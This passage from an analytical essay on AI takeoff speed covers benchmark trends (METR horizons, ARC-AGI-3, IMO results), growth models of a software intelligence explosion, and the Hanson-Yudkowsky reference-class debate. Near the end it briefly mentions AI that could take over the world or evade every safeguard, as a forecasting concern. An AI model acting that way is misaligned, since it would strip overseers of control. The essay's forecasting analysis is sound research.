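A smooth average still provides some evidence about generalisation. If 40 of the 100 skills depended on one missing ability, the average would leap by 40 points when a model acquired it. Neither series shows such a leap, so no recent advance seems to have unlocked a large share of the tested skills at once. This counts somewhat against the idea that one small design change brings very wide generalisation, at least for the changes developers have found so far. It doesn't rule out such a change later, and neither series would show a leap in abilities that its tests don't cover.

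### Practised tasks and real work

A longer time horizon could mean that a model generalises better, or that its developers trained it on more tasks like METR's. These tasks are self-contained and have exact success criteria that a computer can check, which also makes them suitable for training models by reinforcement learning. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with time horizons of very different lengths, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The similar trends could come from one general ability or from companies training on one field after another.

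Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's time horizon is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. Among other objections, he points out that the tasks rarely punish mistakes, involve no other agents, and seldom require economising on a scarce resource. He also criticises METR's small and unrepresentative sample of professionals. This sampling problem casts less doubt on the trend in the horizon than on its level, because the doubling time changed little when ErnestScribbler varied the human completion times. But the unrealistic tasks limit what both the trend and the level can show about ordinary work.

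METR's newer tests support part of this criticism. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported an update to the suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but the models lagged on work that needed judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

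OpenAI's *Research acceleration* uses records of the company's own research to estimate how often its agents succeed at real work. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Across tasks of all lengths, the agents succeeded at 79% of those that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

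Fitting a METR-style curve to these two pairs of figures gives a rough 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. These horizons are far shorter than the 16 hours or more that METR measured for Mythos Preview, but their growth rate is close to the benchmark's. The 80% horizon barely grew, from about 13 minutes to 16, because success improved relatively more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones.

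In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam emphasises the 80% figure and argues that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. On the rough calculation above, he is right that they greatly overstate it, but whether the gap is widening depends on the success rate one chooses. The 80% result is also the less reliable of the two, since it extrapolates to tasks of a few minutes from data on tasks of two hours or more. Researchers may also have given agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

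### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to come closer to testing generalisation. Each task is a small game without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and apply what it has learned to harder levels. People can solve all the games. Systems score higher for finishing in few moves compared with human players, so a system that tries everything until something works gets a low score.

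The best leading model scored about 0.5% when the test appeared in March 2026, according to the revised version of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. Astra also scored 99.9% that month with a different harness (the software that shows a model the game state, manages its memory and passes on its moves).

The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, which it uses for every developer's model. The higher score came from one with memory features designed by OpenAI. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with earlier models. The better harness may be more relevant to a company deciding whether AI can do a job, since customers can use it too. But plotting 30% in July and 99.9% in September on one graph would make the whole gain look like the model's, when part of it came from the surrounding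 software.

On the standard harness alone, models' scores still rose from almost nothing to more than half of the maximum in six months. Models may have become much better at learning unfamiliar rules, but once the test was public, developers knew what kind of game it contained and could train their models on similar ones. The scored games themselves were still unfamiliar, so the rise is evidence that models generalise from some small games to others. It is much weaker evidence that they generalise to work that has little in common with those games.

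### How wide the human range is

Yudkowsky has long argued that the difference between the least and most intelligent people is tiny compared with the full range of possible minds. People share nearly the same genes and the same brain design, so he expects AI to pass from below the weakest human to above the strongest very quickly. Grace and others at AI Impacts pointed to games in which machines took decades to get from one level to the other.

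| Skill | Around weak or average human level | Expert level | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Mac Hack plays in tournaments, 1967 | Deep Blue beats the world champion, 1997 | 30 years |
| Go | Programs play like weak amateurs, about 1990 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, 2016 | about 25 years |
| Programming contests | AlphaCode matches the median contestant, 2022 | o3 beats 99.8% of contestants, 2024 | under 3 years |
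| Graduate-level science questions | GPT-4 does about as well as skilled non-experts, 2023 | o1 outscores specialists, 2024 | about 18 months |

How long a field takes to cross the human range depends on both the width of the range and the speed of progress, so the much faster later crossings don't show that the range is narrower in programming than in chess. If computing power doubled every 18 months while chess programs improved, it doubled 20 times between 1967 and 1997. A field whose computing power quadruples every year would get 20 doublings in ten years. Through hardware alone, it would cross a range of the same width three times as fast, before counting any increase in spending or number of researchers.

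The measured speed of progress also depends on which system the trend starts from. AlphaCode was a specialised competitive programming system that generated huge numbers of candidate programs. General language models started later and improved faster, from the 11th percentile of contestants with GPT-4o to the 99.8th with o3 in about seven months. Progress in Go was also fastest near the end. AlphaGo beat a European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, five months later.

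Chess and Go show that it can take a lot of effort for AI to cross the range of human skill, but the recent cases suggest that it may take only a year or two in fields where companies now concentrate their spending. Once AI performs at the level of an average professional, it therefore may not take decades to surpass the best.

But AI crosses the human range at different times in different skills. Machines passed the best humans at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016. In late 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed most research tasks lasting four to eight hours. Davidson measures takeoff by the share of cognitive work that AI can do. By that measure, takeoff can be gradual even when each crossing takes only months, if AI crosses the human range in one skill after another. A fast takeoff would require AI to cross it in many skills at nearly the same time.

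### The forecasts of 2021 and 2022

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a question about the near future on which they disagreed, and settled on one about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI could win a gold medal at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, under conditions like those for human contestants. Yudkowsky gave more than 16%.

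In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a system had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), scoring 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. Official IMO markers graded Google DeepMind's answers, and OpenAI hired former medallists to grade its own. Both systems failed on the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest. Christiano had given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of these contests.

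Since Yudkowsky had thought gold at least twice as likely as Christiano had, the result should double the odds of the view behind his forecast relative to the view behind Christiano's, which is a modest update. Both men had thought gold unlikely, as had other forecasters. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, who have an excellent record on earlier questions, gave gold by 2025 a 2.3% chance, and AI experts gave it 8.6%.

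The question also tested how soon AI would reach this level more than how suddenly. Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points at the 2024 contest, one short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, however, and some solutions took up to three days. By 2025 the systems read the problems in ordinary language and answered within the contest's time limit. This was very fast progress, but the 2024 score had given a year's notice that gold was close. The 2025 result is better evidence against Christiano's low estimate of the pace than against his expectation that heavily funded technologies improve in steps.

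The smooth trends since 2021 favour Christiano a little on that second point. Spending on AI rose enormously, and the broad measures of capability changed slope without a large jump. Yudkowsky can accept this too, because he had already argued that totals stay smooth while their parts change abruptly. They mainly disagree about what happens once AI can do nearly all of the research that improves AI, and no contest or benchmark before then tests that directly.

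## Growth models fitted to past returns on research

Nobody has yet seen AI do nearly all of the research that improves AI, so several economists and forecasters use the record of human research to estimate how much progress a given amount of research effort produces. They then replace the human researchers in the calculation with AI systems and work out whether progress would accelerate. Their forecast can differ completely from the past trend, because it assumes only that the relation between effort and results stays the same.

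The replacement matters because AI labour can grow much faster than human labour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year worldwide, while the total cognitive work of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of people. Part of this growth comes from buying more chips. Most of the models below leave that part out and are about a possible software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating while the number of chips and human researchers stays the same.

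### The research equation

The models build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $R$ is research effort, and $\delta$ is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent $\lambda$ accounts for duplicated work. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress. As in Kremer's model, $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. As they get harder to find, the growth rate that a fixed number of researchers can achieve keeps falling.

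Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how AI changes this. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software, or how much research it can do with a given amount of computing power $C$. If AI does all the research, effort is $R = CA$, and the growth rate becomes

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Growth here depends on size, with exponent $B = \lambda - \beta$. With $C$ fixed, progress accelerates if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, or equivalently if $r = \lambda/\beta$ is greater than one. $r$ is also the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Unlike the Epoch Capabilities Index, efficiency has a natural unit, since doubling it lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.

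Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and efficiency first doubles in 12 months:

- If $\beta$ is 0.25, $r$ is 2. Twice as many AI researchers make 41% more progress, and harder ideas take back part of the gain, so the growth rate rises by 19%. The next doublings take 10.1, 8.5 and 7.1 months.
- If $\beta$ is 1, $r$ is 0.5. Twice as many AI researchers still make 41% more progress, but harder ideas halve the result, so the growth rate falls by 29%. The next doublings take 17, 24 and 34 months.

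Takeoff speed depends on both $r$ and any jump in total effort when AI takes over from human researchers. If effort rises a hundredfold in this example, progress becomes ten times as fast, and the first doubling takes 1.2 months instead of 12.

| $r$ | Time for 5 doublings (32-fold) | Time for 20 doublings (a million-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13 months | 247 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 24 months |
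| 1.2 | 5.4 months | 15 months |
| 2 | 4.4 months | 7.3 months |
| 4 | 3.8 months | 5.2 months |

Five doublings would have taken five years at the original pace. After the jump they take about a year even if $r$ is only 0.5, and raising $r$ from 1 to 4 saves about two months. The value of $r$ makes an enormous difference only over many doublings. So if AI needs only a few doublings to get from human level to far beyond it, takeoff could be very fast even without a software intelligence explosion.

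### Davidson's model of 2023

Davidson's takeoff speeds report was an earlier step towards these models. He modelled how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%, using "effective compute", which combines the computing power used for training with the quality of the algorithms.

His median guess was that training an AI to do every cognitive task would take $10^{36}$ calculations with the algorithms of 2020, and that an AI able to do 20% of tasks would need 10,000 times fewer. Higher spending, better chips and better algorithms close this gap. He modeled progress in chips and algorithms with research equations like Jones's. As AI automates more tasks, it also speeds up this research.

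Crossing the gap would take 5.7 years if effective compute grew fivefold a year, and two years if it grew a hundredfold a year. Davidson expected growth to be faster than fivefold and thought a hundredfold was possible. In his simulations, AI's help with research shortened the crossing by a factor of about 2.5. Assuming that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100, he gave about a 25% chance that the crossing takes less than a year, 50% that it takes less than three years and 80% that it takes less than ten, but warned that these numbers were not robust.

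The size of the gap is the weakest part of the model, and Davidson estimated it partly from the hominid record. Making an AI model three times as large, roughly the difference between chimpanzee and human brains, takes about ten times as much computing power if the training data also triple. If chimpanzees could do less than 20% of human tasks, the gap might be only tenfold, and growth of fivefold a year would close it in 17 months. But Davidson also noted that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, mostly in farming, using methods that did not bring them close to automating the rest. If AI has similarly uneven strengths, the gap could be much larger than 10,000-fold.

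### Estimates of r

Later models avoid the gap by starting from AI that can already do all AI research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson take this approach in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and conclude that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Tom Houlden's follow-up that year, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, also allows for a period when people and AI share the work.

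*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares its estimates of $r$ with those of Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024), who used computer chess, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), who used language models and computer vision.

| Estimate | Software | Central $r$ | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several fields | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
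| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | AI on fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

All but one of these ranges either start at one or include values both above and below it. With Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of 1.2, the example above gives a million-fold improvement in 15 months. At 0.4, the low end of their range, the first five doublings alone take 22 months.

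These values are still high compared with those for other research. The estimate of $\beta$ for American research as a whole, about 3.1, implies an $r$ of only about 0.3 if $\lambda$ is one. Extra effort has apparently produced unusually large gains in software, so someone could doubt explosive growth in the whole economy and still take a software intelligence explosion seriously.

The table includes chess because progress in chess software is well documented. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that frequent data on software progress are rare, partly because running times and computing costs are hard to obtain. The chess program Stockfish is an exception. But improving a program that already plays one game extremely well may be harder or easier than improving a general AI system.

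The simplest way to estimate $r$ is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. According to one of Tadepalli's sources, the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed standard halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have doubled about every 9.7 months since late 2022. Dividing 9.7 by 8.4 gives an $r$ of 1.15.

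The estimate of $r$ depends heavily on the definition of effort. The number of research and engineering staff across the whole sector grows by only about 23% a year, which would give an $r$ of almost 5. If the computing power used for experiments also counts as effort, $r$ falls to about 0.86. The example also combines efficiency data from one period with staff data from another, so its estimate of 1.15 is much less precise than it looks.

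### Two conditions instead of one

In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can replace any brilliant one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Under the equation, enough copies of a weak AI model could likewise replace a strong one.

Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks that cannot easily replace one another. Software progress then has two parts. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a unit of computing power does on those tasks. With $L$ human researchers, AI labour equal to $X$ researchers, and a share $\alpha$ of tasks that AI can do, total research effort has two ceilings:

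$$R \le \frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad R \le L + X$$

The elasticity $\sigma$ again measures how easily one task can replace another. Tadepalli's preferred value is 0.61. At that value, if AI can do half the tasks, the first ceiling is about six times what the human researchers could do alone, however many AI workers there are. If AI can do 90%, the ceiling is about 370 times. But if the available chips can do only as much work as the company's existing researchers, total effort at most doubles, even if AI can do nearly every task.

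A software intelligence explosion therefore requires both ceilings to rise fast enough. In terms of growth rates that can be estimated, the conditions are

$$r_E = \frac{g_{\nu}}{g_R} > 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_C = \frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R} > 1$$

In the efficiency condition, $g_{\nu}$ is the growth rate of efficiency and $g_R$ is the growth rate of research staff. In the capability condition, $g_h$ is the growth rate of METR's time horizon, $s$ is the share of that growth due to software rather than computing power, and $k$ describes how research work divides between short and long tasks.

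Tadepalli assumes that the time horizon doubles every 131 days, attributes 46% of its growth to software, and estimates $k$ at 1.31. At that value, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that previously only humans could do. The capability returns $r_C$ are 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The efficiency returns $r_E$ are much closer to the threshold, at 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

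Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied all the inputs. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on input ranges chosen to span the published evidence.

### Why efficiency matters most

The efficiency returns are so close to the threshold of one that small changes in the data move them across it. Lowering the baseline estimate by about 6% would rule out an explosion in the model. The capability returns could fall much further without ruling one out. Learning the exact rate of efficiency progress would therefore remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all five other inputs would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and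 in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

On this model, learning the exact growth rate of the time horizon, one of the most closely watched trends in AI, would remove almost none of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion will happen.

Tadepalli averages four measures of efficiency progress, giving half the weight to the first. The last column below shows each measure's growth rate divided by the growth rate of research staff, as if that measure were used alone.

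| Evidence | Efficiency gain per year | $r_E$ from this evidence alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on science questions, after allowing for better hardware | 3.2 times | 1.36 |
| Computing power to train language models to a fixed standard | 2.7 times | 1.15 |
| Computing power to train image classifiers to a fixed standard | 2.5 times | 1.07 |
| Improvements in language models that work equally well at any scale | 1.1 times | 0.10 |

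The first measure is the most relevant, because the number of AI researchers depends on the cost of running models rather than training them. But it is based on a small set of models from between April 2024 and November 2025. The fourth is far below the others and far outside the range Tadepalli uses for efficiency progress. A rough recalculation that treats the four as competing hypotheses still gives about a 57% chance that the efficiency returns are above one, close to Tadepalli's 56%, but also a one in six chance that they are far from one.

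The capability estimate is less certain than the simulations suggest. The estimate of $k$ uses only 15 tasks longer than four hours. Including tasks longer than one hour lowers $k$ to 0.52, and if tasks also cannot replace one another at all, $r_C$ falls to about 0.54.

Tadepalli assumes that the success rate used to define the horizon doesn't matter, since METR found the same doubling times at 50% and 80%. OpenAI's records of its own research suggest that it does. The rough 50% horizon calculated from them grows at a rate that would give capability returns of about 3, but the 80% horizon grows much more slowly and would give only about 0.6. The 80% figure is unreliable, but it shows how the capability condition could fail if research requires AI to succeed consistently, not just occasionally.

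### The time each round takes

These equations also assume that every improvement starts helping with the next one immediately. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a system before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time, and shows that it limits how explosive growth can be.

Suppose an AI's ability starts at 1 and each three-month round adds the square of its current value. Its ability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then, after 15 months, over three million. The continuous version of the same rule reaches infinity after three months, when the version with rounds has only doubled. Growth in rounds of fixed length can be much faster than exponential, but it never reaches infinity, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any date.

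Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds of improvement get shorter quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into that time. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined AI researchers doubling the speed of the computers they ran on. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year, then six months, and so on, and the speed would reach infinity after four years. The size of the gains matters much less, because even small and shrinking gains are enough if they add up without limit.

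Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the machines that print chips takes decades, and improving the main training run of a language model takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes AI better, so the gains from rewriting it would soon run out. In the example above with $r$ at 4, the twentieth doubling takes about six hours, which is impossible if that doubling requires weeks of training.

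Ord finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI shortened the rounds, settle at a very fast exponential rate once the rounds could not get any shorter, and finally level off. This is a strong objection to predicting infinite growth but a weak one to predicting fast takeoff. He points out that AI that made research ten times as fast would bring a decade of progress each year even if the growth rate never rose again.

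### Experiments and weak links

Neither Tadepalli's model nor the simple equation includes the computing power that researchers need for experiments. Even a very large number of AI researchers could spend most of their time waiting for results. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers this objection using an estimate from American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. If the same figure applies to AI research, and labour and computing power start with equal weight, unlimited AI labour would make software progress at most six times as fast as today, and diminishing returns would then slow it.

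That limit depends heavily on the elasticity. Under the same assumptions, an elasticity of 0.5 allows only a doubling of speed, 0.9 allows about a 500-fold increase, and anything above one removes the limit. Factories may also be a poor guide to research, since researchers can often choose smaller experiments or think longer about each result.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity for AI research directly in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025). Tadepalli reports that they got opposite answers from two definitions of the computing input. When they counted all research computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, so labour could easily replace computing power. When they counted experiments at the scale of the leading models, it was −0.10, effectively zero, which means extra researchers achieve nothing without extra computing power. The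 standard errors, 0.34 and 0.18, are small compared with the gap between the results, so the disagreement comes from the definitions rather than noise.

The right definition depends on whether developers can learn what they need from small experiments. Some ideas work at small scale and fail at large scale, so developers probably need some large experiments. Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, and could continue to do so. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given quality. But this helps less if the leading models keep growing and each experiment has to match their scale.

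Any other slow task can have the same effect. In *Past automation and future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue that such "weak links" limit explosive growth. They study the economy as a whole, but Tadepalli's model of AI research works in almost the same way. If tasks cannot replace one another at all and people still have to do 1% of the work, total research effort can rise at most a hundredfold. Reducing that share to 0.1% raises the maximum to a thousandfold. Weak links therefore prevent a lasting explosion only if the remaining human share shrinks too slowly. Even a temporary limit, though, could turn a sudden takeoff into one that lasts years.

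### When AI replaces the researchers

The historical estimates come from a period when people did nearly all the research and had more computing power every year. In a software intelligence explosion, AI would do most of the research without that growth in computing power, so past returns might not hold.

Growing scale may have produced much of the past progress. One of Tadepalli's sources reports a 6,930-fold gain in the efficiency of language models between 2012 and 2023, and all but a 2.6-fold gain came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. With a fixed number of chips, developers could not rely on ever larger training runs to make such changes more valuable. This is a reason to think that the higher estimates overstate the returns when computing power is fixed. But $r$ wouldn't necessarily fall to 0.1, because developers already train at enormous scale, and new ideas that work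 best there would help at once.

Duplicated work among copies of one model could also lower the returns. If it halved $\lambda$, it would halve $r$ and lower Tadepalli's efficiency estimate from 1.07 to about 0.5. But copies could also coordinate better than people, since each can read everything the others have tried. Nobody has measured which effect is larger when AI does most of the research.

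Other errors would make the historical estimates too low. If companies hired their strongest researchers first, effective effort grew more slowly than staff numbers, and each unit of effort produced more progress than the estimates imply. Ord also notes that models of efficiency leave out the option of making AI more intelligent, so they may underestimate what AI could do. Tadepalli counts an AI with better research judgement than any human only as more efficient at an existing task, but such an AI might find ideas that no number of weaker researchers would.

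Data from the last year or two are also harder to interpret because AI now contributes to the research. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Dividing progress by growth in human staff therefore counts AI's work as human work and overestimates $r$. Tadepalli avoids this by assuming that AI's share of the research was small during the period studied, an assumption that becomes less reasonable with each new year of data.

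*The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, takes the more direct approach of measuring the feedback while it is happening. Cunningham and colleagues also separate capability from efficiency, but whereas Tadepalli derives returns from a detailed model, they focus on how strongly progress responds to changes in its inputs. Their approach needs fewer assumptions but can make less use of historical data. If a 1% improvement in AI currently raises the absolute pace of improvement by more than 1%, progress is accelerating, whatever the reason.

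Even a precise measurement of this kind would apply only to the present stage. Ord shows that returns over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because they may rise or fall later. The early speed of takeoff also depends heavily on how much total research effort jumps when AI can work without people. The size of that jump depends on the number of available chips, the cost of running each AI researcher and the need for experiments. It can't be estimated from records of human research, which contain no comparable event.

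## Which history counts, and how much it can weigh

All these arguments rely on what forecasters call a reference class, a set of past cases treated as similar enough to AI to learn from. Forecasters have no agreed rule for choosing a reference class, and different choices have led careful people to opposite conclusions about takeoff.

### The debate of 2008

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about AI in late 2008. They disagreed most about whether a single machine could suddenly outgrow everyone else. Hanson saw a less than 1% chance that one hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning, and he thought Yudkowsky put the chance above 10%. Hanson also thought they agreed that long-term trends are suggestive but not strong evidence about the future.

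Hanson argues that every useful way of thinking about a thing ignores most of its details. We can estimate how hard a hammer hits from little more than its length and the mass of its head, and we can decide whether to hold it up in a thunderstorm knowing only that it is long and conducts electricity. In the same way, AI can be new in its details and still belong to a familiar category, such as systems that grow by accumulating knowledge. Economists have spent decades testing their ideas about such systems on many cases, whereas Yudkowsky had worked out his categories himself. In a later post, *Vet Abstractions*, Hanson still calls this his main criticism of discussions of AI risk. He advises people to look for examples and check which of their abstract claims hold.

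Hanson's best example was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, long before most people had seen a computer. If self-improving tools let small groups get far ahead of the world, this group should have had a good chance of doing so. Instead, it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson attributes this to most tools needing thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

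Yudkowsky answers that inventing better tools differs from rewriting the brain that uses them. He is right, but Engelbart's failure is still a useful warning, because a feedback loop that improves only part of the work is soon limited by the rest. AI will be in that position until it can do nearly everything its developers do.

Yudkowsky accepts that past cases are the best guide when a new case resembles many earlier ones, but he thinks they are a poor guide when the causes behind a trend change. His best example is Moore's law, the doubling of computing power about every 18 months. Human engineers produced that trend. If minds that thought a million times as fast replaced them, those minds would do a year's thinking in about 31 seconds, and it would be very strange if computing power still took 18 months to double.

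This argument convincingly supports the conclusion that progress would speed up, but it doesn't show by how much, since faster minds would still have to wait for factories and experiments. Yudkowsky said his view was strong enough only for loose, qualitative predictions of this kind.

He nevertheless drew a much stronger conclusion about AI that improves itself. He compared past progress to a bond whose owner spends the interest, and self-improvement to one whose owner reinvests it. He argued, again in 2013, that a self-improving AI should either stall or improve explosively, and that anything in between is unlikely.

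The growth equation with exponent $B$ can be used to check this. Suppose AI's ability first doubles in one year, and $B$ is either slightly above zero or slightly below it:

| Time since the start | Ability if $B$ is 0.25 | Ability if $B$ is −0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 years | 13 times | 6 times |
| 6 years | 236,000 times | 21 times |

Yudkowsky is right that a small difference in returns eventually makes an enormous difference to the outcome. But the two cases look similar for about three years, and progress in the slower one is still continuing after six. So a wider range of returns than he suggests would produce progress that people could follow for a while, unless the first doubling is very short. If it took a week instead of a year, the two cases would look similar for only about three weeks.

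Neither Hanson's use of tested categories nor Yudkowsky's reasoning about causes predicted how AI would develop. Hanson guessed that simulated human brains would come first, and Yudkowsky thought it more likely that programmers would write the first machine intelligence directly. Companies instead trained large neural networks on human text. This is a reason to trust both methods only for broad conclusions.

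The two methods can also be combined. The research equation behind models of a software intelligence explosion is the kind of tested category Hanson wants. When economists replace the human researchers in it with AI, they explicitly change the cause, as Yudkowsky wants. They still have to assume that the returns measured for human researchers would also hold for AI.

### Reference class tennis

In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky calls it "reference class tennis" when each side of an argument keeps proposing a different set of past cases. One person dismissed the idea of an intelligence explosion because it resembled earlier beliefs in the coming of a new world, all of which had supposedly proved false. Hanson compared it to the starts of new growth modes and expected a very large change.

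*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists the cases each side prefers. Yudkowsky cites nuclear weapons, the first aeroplane, Bitcoin, the difference between chimpanzees and humans, and AlphaGo. Christiano cites the agricultural and industrial revolutions, chess programs, ships, computers and world output.

Forecasters who agree on the reference class can still disagree about the speed of takeoff. The same post describes Hanson as expecting a gradual AI revolution over decades, like those of farming and industry. But Hanson used those two revolutions to predict that the next transition would take a few years at most and leave output doubling every week to month. If the new transition lasts as long as the old ones did, it will take decades or centuries, but if it multiplies the growth rate as much as they did, the world will change beyond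 recognition within a few years. Forecasters therefore also need a reason to expect one feature of the old cases to recur and not another.

A reference class works best when the new case resembles the old ones at least as much as they resemble each other. Someone who wants to know how long a kitchen renovation will take can look at hundreds of others. Hanson's class has two economic transitions, or four if it includes the first animal brains and the first humans. AI Impacts has many more cases, but those cases, such as ships and bridges, resemble each other far more than they resemble AI.

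With so few cases, it matters how confident a forecaster is that the pattern will continue. When Yudkowsky asked Hanson in 2008 how surprised he would be if it didn't, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half. His forecast is therefore much more modest than a doubling time of a few weeks suggests.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that patterns have failed completely before. For billions of years after the Big Bang, nothing in the universe copied itself and passed on its improvements. No one could have predicted life by extrapolating trends from that period. Extrapolation can therefore miss the most important event in a record, but this doesn't show that AI will be another such event.

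### Smooth on one scale, abrupt on another

People who agree on the cases can still disagree about whether they contain a jump. The Astral Codex Ten post gives the GPT series of language models as an example. Matthew Barnett, a commenter, pointed out that these models mostly continued the earlier trend in perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. Perplexity is lower the better a model predicts the next word. Another commenter, Gwern, replied that nobody could have used that trend to predict when the models would become useful. A model that scored 0.90 on a closely related measure was largely useless, while one that scored 0.80 was useful, and nobody could tell why from the numbers.

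The same progress can look both smooth and abrupt. Suppose, for example, that a task takes 1,000 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and each new model makes a quarter as many mistakes as the last.

| Model | Chance of a mistake at each step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.6% | 0.00001% |
| Second | 0.4% | 2% |
| Third | 0.1% | 37% |
| Fourth | 0.025% | 78% |

On a logarithmic scale, the mistakes fall in a straight line, but the success rate stays close to zero for two models and then leaps. Anyone who knew that the task had 1,000 steps could still have predicted the leap from the first two models. People can use a smooth trend to foresee a leap only if they know which level on it matters.

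Yudkowsky complained that gradualists point to a smooth line and then expect smoothness in abilities that the line doesn't measure. Christiano answered that he was willing to predict gradual change in the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it, or any benchmark in current use. He said Yudkowsky should propose a better measure if he thought these were the wrong ones. That challenge is fair but hard to meet, because Yudkowsky is most worried about an AI's ability to take over the world, and nobody can safely measure how close a system is to succeeding.

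The right unit for measuring takeoff therefore depends on what people need to prepare for. A government planning for unemployment needs to know how much work AI can do, and that total may rise gradually because it combines many tasks. A developer worried about losing control needs to know whether a system could evade every safeguard, and progress on that measure may look more like the last column of the table.

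Sometimes a trend line is smooth only because of how someone calculated it. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argues that steady progress since 2012 counts against an intelligence explosion. But El Louadi derived the trend line from the growth in computing power, using a formula in which performance improves smoothly with computing power, so no jump could have appeared in it.

El Louadi also reports that yearly gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose steeply. He takes this as a sign of diminishing returns. But no model can score above 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached the maximum. Going from 80% to 90% halves the number of errors, and so does going from 90% to 95%, although the second gain is half as many points.

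### What any observer would find

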